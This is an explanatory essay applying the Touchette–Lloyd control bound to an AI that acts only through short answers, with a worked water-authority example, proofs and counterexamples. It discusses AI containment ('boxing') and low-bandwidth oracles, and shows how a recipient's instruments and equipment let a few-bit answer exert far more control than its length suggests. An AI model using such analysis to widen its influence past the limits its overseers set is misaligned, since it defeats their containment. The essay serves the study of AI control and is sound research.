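# What the Touchette–Lloyd bound says about an AI that acts only through answers to people

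## An AI that only answers, and the people who act on it

The Touchette–Lloyd bound is a theorem that relates how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system to how much the controller knows about that system. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, using a binary switch and a chaotic equation as examples. The theorem holds for any controller, however intelligent, which is why some people who worry about very capable AI have taken an interest in it. One natural application is to an AI that can affect the world only by giving answers that a person or an institution reads and acts on.

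Suppose a town's water authority finds that a pollutant is entering the supply through one of 1,024 pipe sections, all equally suspect. The authority has four plans ready, one for each quarter of the town. Each plan is to shut the quarter off from the rest, send crews to trace the source, and seal the faulty section. An AI that has the complaints and the pressure records replies with a single digit from 1 to 4, and the duty manager orders that plan. By evening the crews have found and sealed the section, and 60,000 people have clean water again.

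Whether the digit controlled the town's water supply or only the manager's choice of plan depends on what we count as the thing being controlled and what we mean by "control".

### From the initial state to the final world

Five variables describe the case, and they apply equally to a hospital acting on a diagnosis or a ministry acting on a forecast.

| Variable | Meaning | In the water case |
|---|---|---|
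| Initial state, X | the world before the AI answers | which of the 1,024 sections has the fault |
| Answer, M | the AI's message, one of at most 2^k possible messages (k bits) | a digit from 1 to 4, so k = 2 |
| Decision, D | the course of action the recipient chooses after reading M | the plan the manager orders |
| Side information, S | what the recipient observes or knows without the AI | the manager's knowledge of the network, the crews' readings |
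| Final world state, W | the world after the recipient has acted | the network that evening |

The chain runs in time order as X → M → D → W, and the AI touches it only at M, its answer channel. Side information enters at two places. The first is the decision, where the manager uses her own knowledge. If she knows that a contractor has already shut the mains in quarter 3, she may overrule an answer of 3, or order plan 3 with changes. The second is execution, when the crews test the water at hydrants and get readings that don't pass through the AI. Each test halves the stretch of pipe that could hold the fault, so eight tests find one section among 256.

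Two recent models of people acting on a machine's output are simpler than this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on whether any procedure can reliably sort harmful outputs from harmless ones, defines a recipient as a function from messages to sequences of actions. The same message therefore always leads to the same actions, whatever else the recipient observes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the recipient more independence. With probability ε the person does what the advice directs, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the advice has no effect, and at ε = 1 the AI is effectively a direct agent working through the person. Oberman deliberately leaves out cases where advice changes what someone does without being followed, such as when a driver hears an odd recommended turn, infers that there is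 traffic ahead, and takes a third route.

That omitted response is ordinary for a water authority. A manager who trusts the AI's data more than its plans might treat an answer of 2 as evidence about where the fault lies, and send crews to quarter 2 without shutting anything off. The decision depends on M and S together, and the recipient may neither obey the answer nor ignore it.

### Entropy, information, and two kinds of control

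Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). When all values are equally likely, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. The fault has 1,024 equally likely positions, so the entropy of its position is 10 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains after learning M: I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M). A correct digit from the AI leaves 256 candidate sections, or 8 bits of entropy, so it carries 10 − 8 = 2 bits of information about the fault.

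A controller is whatever sets an influence, and a controlled system is whatever changes state under that influence. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, merge the sensor that estimates the state and the actuator that changes it into one controller, and they do not specify what the controller or the controlled system is made of. The pipe network can be the controlled system, with 1,024 possible faults, and the controller is then whoever picks which of 1,024 sections to seal. The manager's decision can also be the controlled system, with four possible values, and the AI is then a controller with four settings. The theorem applies to either pairing, and the analyst has to choose which one to use.

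Open-loop control means acting without information about the current state of the system. Crews that seal section 1 every time, wherever the fault is, start with 10 bits of uncertainty and end with 10, because 1,024 outcomes are still equally likely (no fault, or a fault in one of the other 1,023 sections). Closed-loop control uses information about the current state. Crews that seal the section their readings point to reduce the uncertainty from 10 bits to 0. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, give a heater on a timer as an example of open-loop control and a thermostat as an example of closed-loop control.

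### The bound in words, and why it appeals

For each bit a controller knows about a system, it can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed knowing nothing. Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a switch that stands at 0 or 1, which the controller may flip or leave alone. If both positions are equally likely, flipping the switch without looking still leaves one bit of entropy. A controller that looks first can always set the switch to 0, using one bit of knowledge to remove one bit of entropy.

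The clause about "knowing nothing" matters because powerful equipment can substitute for knowledge. If the authority could flush all 1,024 sections at once, it would clear the fault wherever it lay, and that one fixed action would remove ten bits without requiring any information. Touchette and Lloyd make the same observation about their switch. The controller needs information there only because its two actions merely rearrange the positions, and an action that forced both positions to 0 would need none.

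The bound is appealing for AI safety because it contains no term for intelligence, speed or computing power. Shovelain and Mckernon build on this with a proposal to contain an AI by restricting what it can learn about its surroundings, so that even a system that drew every possible inference from its data would lack the bits it needed to escape.

Their proposal restricts what goes into the AI. A parallel hope is that restricting what comes out would limit the AI's control over the world. An AI may know a great deal, but if it acts only through its answers, only the information in those answers can affect the world, and an answer chosen from 2^k possibilities carries at most k bits about anything. If we treat the answer as the controller's setting and the world as the controlled system, the bound seems to imply that a k-bit answer gives at most k bits of control over the world beyond what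 a fixed answer would have achieved. A yes or no would give at most one bit, but a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits a character, could give up to 16,000, so the hope is only of interest where answers are very short. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe such a design, a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that picks from a fixed list of permitted answers, though they base its safety on the choice of list and not on entropy.

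### The argument under test

In the same paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke write that even behind perfect containment, "the AI can affect the world through its answers." The counter-argument to the hope is a more precise version of this worry. On this view, the theorem is correct, but the hope depends on choosing the wrong controlled system.

On this view, a k-bit answer controls the recipient's decision. It can pick out at most 2^k alternatives, so the AI chooses among at most 2^k courses of action. The recipient then acts with observations, staff, machinery and legal authority that did not come through the answer channel, and these can turn a two-bit answer into a change of almost any size. The bound therefore limits control of the recipient's decision but not control of the world.

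In the water case, the AI's digit supplied 2 bits about the fault and the hydrant readings supplied the other 8. Together, the AI and the authority had 10 bits of information and removed 10 bits of entropy, which the theorem permits. An observer who counted only the AI's 2 bits would think that something had broken the bound.

The idea has been disputed in a more abstract setting. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses locks as its main example. Someone who has the combination to a safe or the password to a bank account can produce effects much larger than the length of the code would suggest, because other people have already set things up so that the code works. A commenter objected that a switch between two possible futures only selects between two options, however remarkable each one is, and that the hard work of narrowing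 the future to those two went into building the switch.

Shovelain and Mckernon have a different reply to examples of this kind. They argue that a password helps only someone who can use it to gather or unlock further information, which a properly contained AI cannot do. That seems right for an AI sealed off from everyone, but the argument is much weaker for an AI with a willing reader, because the reader can use the password for it. In quarter 2, the crews take eight readings that the AI never sees, and the fault still gets sealed.

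### What "control" means in the argument

The post and the comment can both be right, because "control" means different things in them. The word has at least three meanings here: producing a large effect, selecting among alternatives, and reducing uncertainty. The counter-argument is stronger under some of these meanings than under others.

If control means producing a large effect, the counter-argument is correct, because bits do not measure households supplied or cubic metres moved. The same problem arises in the philosophy of biology. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses cases in which the presence of one protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein merely "permits" the process, and they reserve "instructive" for causes that shape what the process produces. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues,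 in *Measuring causal specificity*, use information theory to measure how finely a cause picks out its effect, and they show that the measure has no definite value without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. An AI that replied with a 1 every day would score zero bits on such a measure, even though each 1 could send forty people out to dig up a street.

The commenter was talking about selection among alternatives, and in that sense the counter-argument as stated goes too far. If the initial state, the side information and the manager's habits are fixed, and nothing happens by chance, four possible digits lead to at most four final worlds. With chance, they lead to at most four probability distributions over final worlds. A short answer can have enormous consequences, but the limit on selection applies to what happens to the pipes as well as to the decision.

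The number of bits also depends on which alternatives one counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) scores a process by how unlikely it is that a random pick from all possible outcomes would do as well. If only one in a million ways of setting the town's valves would give everyone clean water, the day's work scores about 20 bits. That score measures the combined work of the AI, the manager, the crews and the people who drew up the four plans. The AI's choice among those plans accounted for two bits.

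Selection measured in bits also does not guarantee that the selector gets what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares the influence an agent's actions have on future states, measured in bits, with the agent's chance of attaining its goals. The paper is about a human assisted by a robot, but the distinction applies here too. Suppose the control room consistently reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3, 3 as 4 and 4 as 1. The AI's digit still determines the plan exactly, at two full bits, but the AI never gets the plan it picked. In the paper's simulations, the measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

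The theorem is about reducing uncertainty, which Touchette and Lloyd treat as necessary for control but not enough for it. A network that reliably ended every day with poison in all its pipes would also have no entropy. If we consider only the reduction of uncertainty, whether the counter-argument holds depends on the recipient. If the crews have no instruments and seal one agreed section in whichever quarter the AI picks, they succeed once in 256 attempts, and the entropy of the network falls from 10 bits to about 9.99. If they have their instruments, the same digit from the AI is part of a process that removes all 10 bits.

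## What Touchette and Lloyd proved

*Physical Review Letters* published the theorem on 7 February 2000. Lloyd was then an associate professor of mechanical engineering and Touchette a graduate student, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher proposes ways to control chaotic systems*. Touchette's master's thesis from the same winter, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), introduces the idea with an example adapted from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Trains reach a junction on one of two tracks, and a railway signalman has to connect the right track before each train arrives. The signalman needs one bit of information per train, or three bits if there are eight tracks. If the junction can take trains from both tracks without switching, the signalman needs no information.

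The theorem has one term for what the equipment can do without information and another for what information adds.

### The inequality

The theorem uses three random variables. X is the state of the controlled system before the controller acts, and X′ is its state afterwards. If the controlled system is the world, X′ is the final world state W. C is the state of the controller, and each value of C triggers one action. The system's dynamics are given by p(x′|x,c), the probability that the system ends in state x′ if it started in x and the controller was in state c.

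In the 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd prove that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δmax + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the starting state and the controller's state, so it measures how much the choice of action reflects the starting state. Δmax is the open-loop maximum, the most entropy a controller with the same actions could remove without any information about the state.

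The letter does not specify the starting distribution from which the uninformed controller begins when Δmax is calculated. In Theorem 10 of the 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd define Δmax as the largest reduction that any single fixed action achieves from any starting distribution, including distributions that the system never has. They also prove that an uninformed controller gains nothing by choosing its action at random, because uncertainty about which action it took can only add to the uncertainty about the system's final state.

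The two papers prove the inequality differently. The letter treats the system, the controller and the environment as a closed whole whose total entropy cannot change, so any entropy the system loses must reappear elsewhere unless the controller shared information with the system at the start. The 2004 proof needs only the ordinary rules of conditional entropy and shows more clearly when a controller falls short of the bound.

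### The proof, one control value at a time

Suppose a controller repeatedly reads a sensor and then acts. We can group the occasions by the value of C. Whenever C has a particular value c, the controller performs the same action, just as a controller with no sensor would. The only difference is that the starting states on those occasions follow the distribution p(x|c) instead of the overall distribution p(x). A closed-loop controller is therefore equivalent to a collection of open-loop controllers, each handling the cases with one value of C.

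No fixed action removes more than Δmax bits from any distribution, and p(x|c) is a distribution like any other. So for every c,

H(X′|C=c) ≥ H(X|C=c) − Δmax.

Averaging over the values of C, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − Δmax.

The left side is the uncertainty about the end state for someone who knows which action the controller took. Someone who doesn't know is on average at least as uncertain, because conditioning cannot raise entropy. Hence H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and so

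H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − Δmax.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) reverses the inequality:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + Δmax.

Since H(X) − H(X|C) is the definition of I(X;C), this is the theorem. (A reader who checks the 2004 paper will find the label "closed" on the baseline in the last line of the proof, where it should be "open".)

The same quantities also give an exact account, with an equals sign:

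H(X) − H(X′) = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)] − I(X′;C).

The bracket is the average entropy that the actions remove from the cases they are applied to, which can't exceed Δmax. The last term is the information that the controller's state still carries about the system after the action, which counts as waste. A controller therefore falls short of the bound if its actions compress less than the best action could, or if the end state still depends on which action it took. By Theorem 11 of the 2004 paper, a controller whose actions all remove the same amount of entropy, with or without a sensor, reaches the bound exactly when the end state doesn't depend on the action.

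### A switch with a faulty sensor

Computer scientists call Touchette and Lloyd's two-position switch a controlled-NOT gate. If C = 0, the switch stays put, and if C = 1, it flips. Both actions only rearrange the positions, so Δmax = 0.

With a perfect sensor, C equals X and the switch always ends at 0, so the controller removes H(X) bits of entropy using H(X) bits of information. The two sides of the inequality are equal in this case, so no tighter bound holds for all controllers.

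Now suppose the sensor gives the wrong reading with probability e. After a correct reading the switch ends at 0, and after a wrong one it ends at 1, wherever it started. The final entropy is therefore that of a coin with bias e, which is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

The controller removes H(X) − h(e) bits and has I(X;C) = H(C) − h(e) bits of information about X. The shortfall is the difference, H(C) − H(X), which is zero if the two starting positions are equally likely. The table compares that case with a switch that starts at 0 nine times out of ten and so has only 0.47 bits of initial entropy.

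| Error rate e | Information, even start (bits) | Entropy removed, even start (bits) | Information, 9-to-1 start (bits) | Entropy removed, 9-to-1 start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With the 9-to-1 start and a 10% error rate, the controller has 0.21 bits of information and achieves nothing. The sensor reads 1 in 18% of cases, and half of those readings are wrong, so flipping the switch doesn't help. When the sensor reads 0, it is almost always right, but the controller would have left the switch alone anyway. No other rule for using the readings does better. All of the controller's information ends up in the waste term, because someone who knew the reading would still know a good deal about the switch's final position.

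At an error rate of one half, the readings give no information about the switch's position. A controller that acts on them flips the switch at random and makes that position more uncertain than before.

Sometimes a better rule recovers the loss. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that estimates an object's position on a line and moves the object back towards zero by the estimated amount. If the sensor noise has the same variance as the position, the sensor supplies half a bit of information, but moving the object by the full estimate removes no entropy, because the final position is just the sensor's error. Moving it by half the estimate removes the full half bit.

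### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The theorem does not hold in general if the baseline is the best open-loop (uninformed) result from the same starting distribution. That baseline would be more natural, since it would measure what the sensor adds in the actual situation. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) quotes the theorem in this form. The form is correct for that paper's worked example, where each action shifts the state by a fixed amount and so removes no entropy from any starting distribution.

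The counterexample comes from *Proof Explained*, a LessWrong walkthrough of the theorem. The state is a string of five binary digits, and the controller enters a string of its own. If the two strings match, the state becomes 00000. If they don't, the state jumps to one of the other 31 strings, all equally likely. A wrong guess is therefore much worse than no guess would be in an ordinary system.

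The post argues the point for any start of intermediate entropy. A start with two equally likely strings, which has 1 bit of entropy, gives a numerical example. A controller that sees the string matches it every time, removing that 1 bit by using 1 bit of information. A blind controller can do no better than enter one of the two candidates. Half the time it is wrong and the state scatters, so the final entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31, or about 3.48 bits. Its best entropy reduction is therefore 1 − 3.48 = −2.48 bits. With that as the baseline, the inequality would require 1 ≤ −2.48 + 1, which is false.

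One bit of observation gained the controller 3.48 bits here, because it resolved the uncertainty about the start and also avoided the penalty for guessing wrong. This penalty can be as large as the dynamics allow. If the baseline covers all starting distributions, it includes a start at a single string known with certainty, which a blind controller can match. A blind controller can't do better from any other start, so Δmax = 0 and the theorem requires 1 ≤ 0 + 1, which holds with equality.

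Touchette discusses a similar case in the thesis under the heading "a counterexample?". A particle is equally likely to be at any of N positions in a box, and a sensor detects which half it is in. The controller has two actions. Each moves a particle in one half of the box to a single position but spreads a particle in the other half over the whole box. With N = 16, the particle's position starts with 4 bits of entropy. A controller that uses the sensor to choose the right action always leaves the particle at one of two positions, so it removes 3 bits of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind controller starting from the same even distribution removes only about 1.17 bits. Adding the sensor's 1 bit gives 2.17, which is less than 3, so the controller with the sensor appears to break the bound. The same happens for every even N above 6.

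The mistake is again in the baseline. If the particle starts somewhere in the half that the action squeezes, a blind controller removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The correct limit is 3 + 1 = 4 bits, and the controller's 3 bits are within it.

Touchette also points out that an analyst studying a particular system doesn't have to search every possible distribution. The proof uses only the distributions p(x|c) that the system has after each reading, so it is enough to maximise over those and the actual starting distribution. That can give a smaller baseline and a more useful limit. Even so, the baseline may be larger than any reduction a blind controller could achieve in the actual situation, and the limit can then be well above anything the real controller could do.

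### Counting the states that one action merges

Maximising over all starting distributions sounds laborious, but if there are finitely many states and nothing happens by chance, it comes down to counting. Each action then sends each starting state to exactly one end state. Take a single action. Anyone who knows the start also knows the end, so the entropy that disappears is the uncertainty about the start that would remain for someone who saw only the end:

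H(X) − H(X′) = H(X|X′).

Let m be the largest number of starting states that the action sends to the same end state. Someone who sees the end state has at most m candidates for the start, and so at most log₂ m bits of uncertainty. The action can't remove more than that from any distribution. It removes exactly that much if the system is equally likely to start in any of those m states, because m possibilities then become one. For the whole set of actions, the rule is

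Δmax = log₂ m,

where m is the count for whichever action merges the most starting states into one.

The controlled-NOT switch never merges its two positions, so m = 1 and Δmax = 0. Flushing the water authority's whole network merges all 1,024 possible faults into one fault-free state, so the rule gives the same 10 bits as before. Sealing one section merges only two states, "fault in this section" and "no fault anywhere". That gives 1 bit, or none if we know there is a fault somewhere.

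*Proof Explained* includes a gentler guessing game that is a better test. A matching guess again turns the state into 00000, but a wrong guess leaves the state unchanged. If the controller enters 11111, the starting strings 11111 and 00000 both end at 00000, and every other string ends where it began. Any other guess also merges two strings, except 00000, which merges none. So m = 2 and Δmax = 1 bit. The post's longer derivation reaches the same value by splitting the starting distribution into a part on those two strings and a part on the rest, then finding the best mixture.

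The blind guess removes that 1 bit only if the starting string is equally likely to be either of the two. If all 32 strings are equally likely, the same guess lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94.

In the post's next example, the controller sees only the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely at the start, the guess is right half the time, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who knew only the dynamics and this drop of 2.17 bits could conclude that the controller had at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information about the string, though it actually had 4. An observer who could also see the guesses could skip the step in the proof that replaces H(X′|C) with H(X′). The average entropy of the end state, given the guess, is 0.94 bits, which raises the lower bound to 3.06 bits.

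The choice of start also affects this kind of inference. If the string always ends in 1, the same controller succeeds every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies that it had at least 3 bits of information. In the harsher game, where wrong guesses scatter the state and Δmax = 0, the same performance implies at least 4 bits, which is the exact amount the controller had.

The counting rule doesn't extend to systems with noise or a continuous range of states, where Δmax can be negative. The logistic map, the chaotic equation in both papers, is one such system. Under all of the controller's settings, small uncertainties about the state grow from one step to the next. At one of the target points that Touchette and Lloyd simulated, the uncertainty grows by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.59 bits, per step. A controller there needs at least 0.59 bits per step just to stop that growth.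 To keep the state inside a given interval, its sensor has to locate the state to within about two thirds of the interval's width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller never did better than this limit, though it came close with a sensor of that type.

### What the theorem leaves out

Cao and Feito (2012) state in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that the theorem covers one actuation, meaning one reading followed by one action. When a controller acts repeatedly, later readings may partly repeat earlier ones, and only the new information counts. Adding up the bits from each round doesn't give a sound general limit. Bania calls the existing multi-step version "very weak".

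The bound also concerns the entropy of the end state for an observer who doesn't know what the controller knows. Suppose a controller reads the switch perfectly and then leaves it alone. The controller now knows the position, but to the observer the switch is as likely as before to be at 0 or 1, so no entropy has been removed. Touchette and Lloyd stress in their 2000 letter that reducing entropy for everyone requires a direct action on the system. By this measure, an AI that tells a water authority exactly where the fault lies has removed no entropy from the network until someone seals the pipe.

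The inequality does not include a target, which is why the poisoned network could have zero entropy. In the table above, a sensor that is always wrong does as well as one that is always right, because it puts the switch at 1 every time. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that other applications may need a different measure, such as a cost or the distance from a target distribution, and *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility among the desired extensions.

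The term I(X;C) measures the controller's information about the starting state but not its influence on the end state, and this omission matters most for an AI that gives answers. Suppose the controller can set the switch to 0 or 1 and chooses by tossing a coin. Its choice is independent of where the switch started, so I(X;C) = 0, yet that choice fully determines the switch's final position. Similarly, an AI that picked one of the water authority's four plans for reasons unconnected with the fault would have zero bits by the theorem's count, but it would still decide which quarter of the town the crews cut off. The limit on selection still applies to that AI, but it doesn't come from the Touchette–Lloyd inequality.

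Touchette notes that a controller may calculate the system's present state from past data without ever observing the system. Such a controller still counts as closed-loop, and the inequality uses the information in whatever the controller bases its choice on. Further processing can't increase the information in those data. It can help the controller choose a better action, as in the example of moving an object by half the estimate, but the theorem has no term for how well the controller uses its information. A controller with full information and a poor understanding of the dynamics can do worse than one with no information.

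### How message length enters

Nothing in the proof refers to messages, channels or the length of an answer. The connection comes from a general property of mutual information, which is that one variable can't tell us more about another than its own entropy:

I(X;C) ≤ H(C).

If C is an answer chosen from at most 2^k possibilities, then H(C) ≤ k, and so I(X;C) ≤ k. This is the only reason a short answer limits the information term, and it holds only if the answer is the controller's whole state. If we also count the crews and their hydrant readings as part of the controller, C can take many more values and the cap rises.

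The cap can also be far above the information actually carried. The sensor with a 10% error rate sends a one-bit reading, which carries only 0.53 bits about a switch that is equally likely to start on or off. A thousand-word answer about the wrong town carries no information about the pipes.

Message length does not limit Δmax in the same way, because Δmax depends on the strongest single action that an answer can trigger. If "yes" makes the authority flush all 1,024 sections and "no" makes it do nothing, the answer has one bit and Δmax is 10 bits. The theorem then limits the reduction to 11 bits, which is more than the 10 bits of entropy the network started with.

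## When the world is the controlled system: the recipient as amplifier

To apply the theorem to the world itself, we put the AI's answer in the controller's place and the world in the system's place. With C = M and X′ = W, the inequality becomes

H(X) − H(W) ≤ Δmax + I(X;M).

The last term is still at most k, so the bound applies to the world. How much it restricts the AI depends on Δmax, which now has to cover everything the recipient can do.

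### What a fixed answer sets in motion

In the theorem, an action is whatever happens to the system while the controller's state stays the same. If an AI controller sends the digit 2, the action lasts from when the water authority's manager reads the 2 until the evening. It includes closing the valves, testing the hydrants, going back when a reading looks odd, and sealing the section. The crews take readings and make corrections all day, but none of that information passes through M. The transition probabilities p(w|x,m) cover the crews' work, along with the pumps and the valves.

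"Open-loop" therefore describes a relation between one controller and one system. Touchette and Lloyd's examples are a throttle and a hand brake, but a controller can be open-loop even when the equipment it sets uses feedback. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and goes on holiday is an open-loop controller of the house, because the setting stays fixed while the thermostat responds to the weather. An AI that sends the same digit every day is in the same position.

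The world's own behaviour can also reduce uncertainty about its state. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) shows that a deterministic system left to itself can lose some of the information in its starting state but never add to it. If every leaking pipe section silted up and closed within a week, all 1,024 starting states would lead to the same end state, and uncertainty would fall by 10 bits even if the answer told the authority to do nothing.

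In the water authority as described, each digit sends the crews to search one quarter. If the digit is always 1, the crews turn any of the 256 faults in quarter 1 into the same repaired network and leave the other 768 faults where they are. At most 256 starting states merge into one, so Δmax = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. A correct digit adds 2 bits of information, so the limit is 10 bits, which the authority achieves.

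Those 8 bits are the reduction from the most favourable start, a fault that is certain to be somewhere in quarter 1. From the actual start, with all 1,024 sections equally suspect, the digit 1 leads to a repair one time in four. Otherwise the fault remains in one of 768 sections. The final entropy is

¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ 1,024 = 8 bits.

So a fixed digit removes 2 bits of entropy and a correct digit removes 10. The AI supplied 2 bits of information, and its answer removed 8 bits more than the best fixed answer. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its gain over open-loop control divided by its information, and they treat an efficiency of 1 as optimal. If we calculate the open-loop result from the actual start, the AI's efficiency is 4.

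The theorem still holds because its baseline covers every starting distribution, but the hope about short answers fails in its natural form. A k-bit answer can give far more than k bits of control beyond what a fixed answer would have achieved, even when control is measured as entropy reduction. This can happen even if the AI is sometimes wrong. If it names the right quarter nine times out of ten, with its errors spread evenly over the other three, the digit carries 1.37 bits and the authority still removes 8.53 bits of entropy.

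### A world with 1,024 states

A more abstract model makes it easier to vary the recipient. The world has 1,024 equally likely states, or 10 bits of entropy, and the AI has four possible answers, or 2 bits. Sixteen of the states form four separate regions of four states each. An able recipient responds to answer m by moving the world into region m, whatever state it started in. The world is then equally likely to be in any of that region's four states.

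Suppose the AI always answers 1. The world ends in region 1 with 2 bits of entropy, so the fixed answer has removed 8 bits even though the AI knows nothing about X. No starting distribution has more than 10 bits of entropy, and this action always leaves 2, so Δmax = 8 bits.

If the AI uses all four answers equally often, the world can end in any of 16 states, so its final entropy is 4 bits and the entropy reduction falls to 6 bits. This holds whether the AI picks its answers at random or with full knowledge of X, because this recipient's equipment erases the starting state. In the exact form of the theorem, the two lost bits are the waste term, I(W;M). But if the AI prefers some of the four regions to others, those two bits measure its control over which region the world ends in.

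The limit for this recipient is 8 + 2 = 10 bits, which is all the entropy the world started with, so the inequality rules nothing out.

Now suppose the recipient can only apply whichever of four permutations the answer names, without looking at the world. Suppose also that the 1,024 states are arranged in a circle, and the four answers shift the world by 0, 256, 512 or 768 places. A shift never merges states, so Δmax = 0 and a fixed answer removes no entropy. An AI that knows which quarter of the circle the world is in can always name the shift that brings it into the first quarter. That leaves 256 possible states, a reduction of 2 bits. The same channel cannot remove more than 2 bits with any four permutations, however much the AI knows.

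A third recipient is also limited to permutations but has instruments. The 1,024 states form 256 groups of four, one of which is region 1. The instruments show which group the world is in but not which of the four positions it occupies. The recipient swaps that group with region 1 and uses the AI's digit to rotate the four positions. If the digit is fixed, the world ends up somewhere in region 1 and the reduction is 8 bits. If the digit gives the position correctly, the world always ends up in the same state and the reduction is 10 bits.

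| Recipient | Δmax (bits) | Removed with a fixed answer | Removed with four random answers | Removed with four well-informed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves any state into the region named | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Applies one of four permutations blindly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Finds the group, then uses the digit for the position | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Touchette and Lloyd also measure influence by the mutual information between the controller's setting and the end state, given the starting state. Its maximum is 2 bits for all three recipients, because the four answers lead to four different results from any one starting state. The recipients differ in how much the AI must know to use those 2 bits. With the first, it can put the world in region 3 without knowing anything about the starting state. With the second, an AI that doesn't know the starting state has no effect on the odds of any outcome,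 because shifting an even distribution leaves it unchanged.

The count also changes if the recipient does nothing until an answer arrives. Silence then leaves all 10 bits in place, while any digit removes 8. But silence is now a fifth possible message, so the channel can carry log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits.

### The AI and the recipient as one controller

Δmax is 8 bits for both the first and the third recipient, although one has powerful equipment and the other has good instruments. We can separate the effects of equipment and instruments by treating the AI and the recipient as a single controller, whose state is the pair (M,S) of answer and side information. An action is now a single physical operation that involves no sensing, such as sealing a particular section. Let Δphys be the most entropy that any one such operation can remove from any starting distribution.

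The next inequality is a derivation made here and does not appear in either of Touchette and Lloyd's papers. In 2004, they left systems with many interacting components to future work. The theorem applied to the joint controller gives

H(X) − H(W) ≤ Δphys + I(X;M,S).

The chain rule for mutual information splits the last term in two:

I(X;M,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;M|S).

Here I(X;M|S) is what the answer adds for someone who already has the side information. It can't exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most k. Hence

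H(X) − H(W) ≤ Δphys + I(X;S) + k.

Only k comes through the answer channel. The other two terms, machinery and side information, are the sources of amplification, and limiting the length of answers changes neither. Written in the order machinery, side information, k, the right-hand side for the three recipients in the table is 8 + 0 + 2, 0 + 0 + 2 and 0 + 8 + 2. The water authority, which can only seal one section at a time, also has 0 + 8 + 2. If it could flush the whole network on a "yes", it would have 10 + 0 + 1.

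Know-how has no separate term in the bound. A crew's knowledge of how to seal a pipe is the same wherever the fault is, so it carries no information about X. It affects Δphys, because it determines which operations the crew can carry out, and it also affects how close the authority comes to the limit.

The term I(X;M|S) can be smaller or larger than the information an outsider would find in the answer. If the manager already knows which quarter has the fault, a correct digit gives them no new information. If the AI scrambles the digit with a random key shared only with the manager, an inspector who compared every answer with the state of the pipes would find no connection, but the digit would give the manager 2 bits. The cap of k bits still holds because it depends only on the number of possible answers.

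We can regard I(X;S) as the recipient's own contribution only if the answer does not influence S. In the water case it strongly influences S, because the crews test only the quarter that the digit names. If the digit is stuck at 1, the readings locate the fault when it is in quarter 1 and otherwise only rule that quarter out, so on average they carry 2.81 bits about the fault. When the digit is correct, the same crews with the same instruments get 8 bits.

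For such cases the chain rule is more useful in the other order, I(X;M) + I(X;S|M), and the limit becomes Δphys + k + I(X;S|M). The joint controller's information rises from 2.81 bits with the stuck digit to 10 with the correct one. Of that gain, 2 bits come from the digit itself and 5.19 from readings that the digit made informative. This is how a two-bit answer could be worth so much more than two bits. Capping the length of answers therefore limits what the AI can tell the recipient, but not what the recipient can find out by looking where the AI points.

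An answer may also tell the recipient about their own equipment. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) study systems in which the controller knows the state but not exactly what each push will do. They measure in bits how fast the controller can bring the state to a fixed target. Suppose a push arrives at either one or three times its intended strength, with equal chances. By their formula for mean squared distance, the best strategy cuts the mean squared distance from the target to a fifth of its previous value at each step, a rate of 1.16 bits. If the controller learns the strength beforehand, which takes one bit, it reaches the target in one step, so its rate is infinite.

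That doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd bound, because the bound applies to entropy, not to distance from a target. From a known start, the first push leaves the state at one of two points and the better-informed push leaves it at one, so the bit of information reduces entropy by exactly one bit.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already worked out much of this relation between information, machinery and control. He started with a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

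| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

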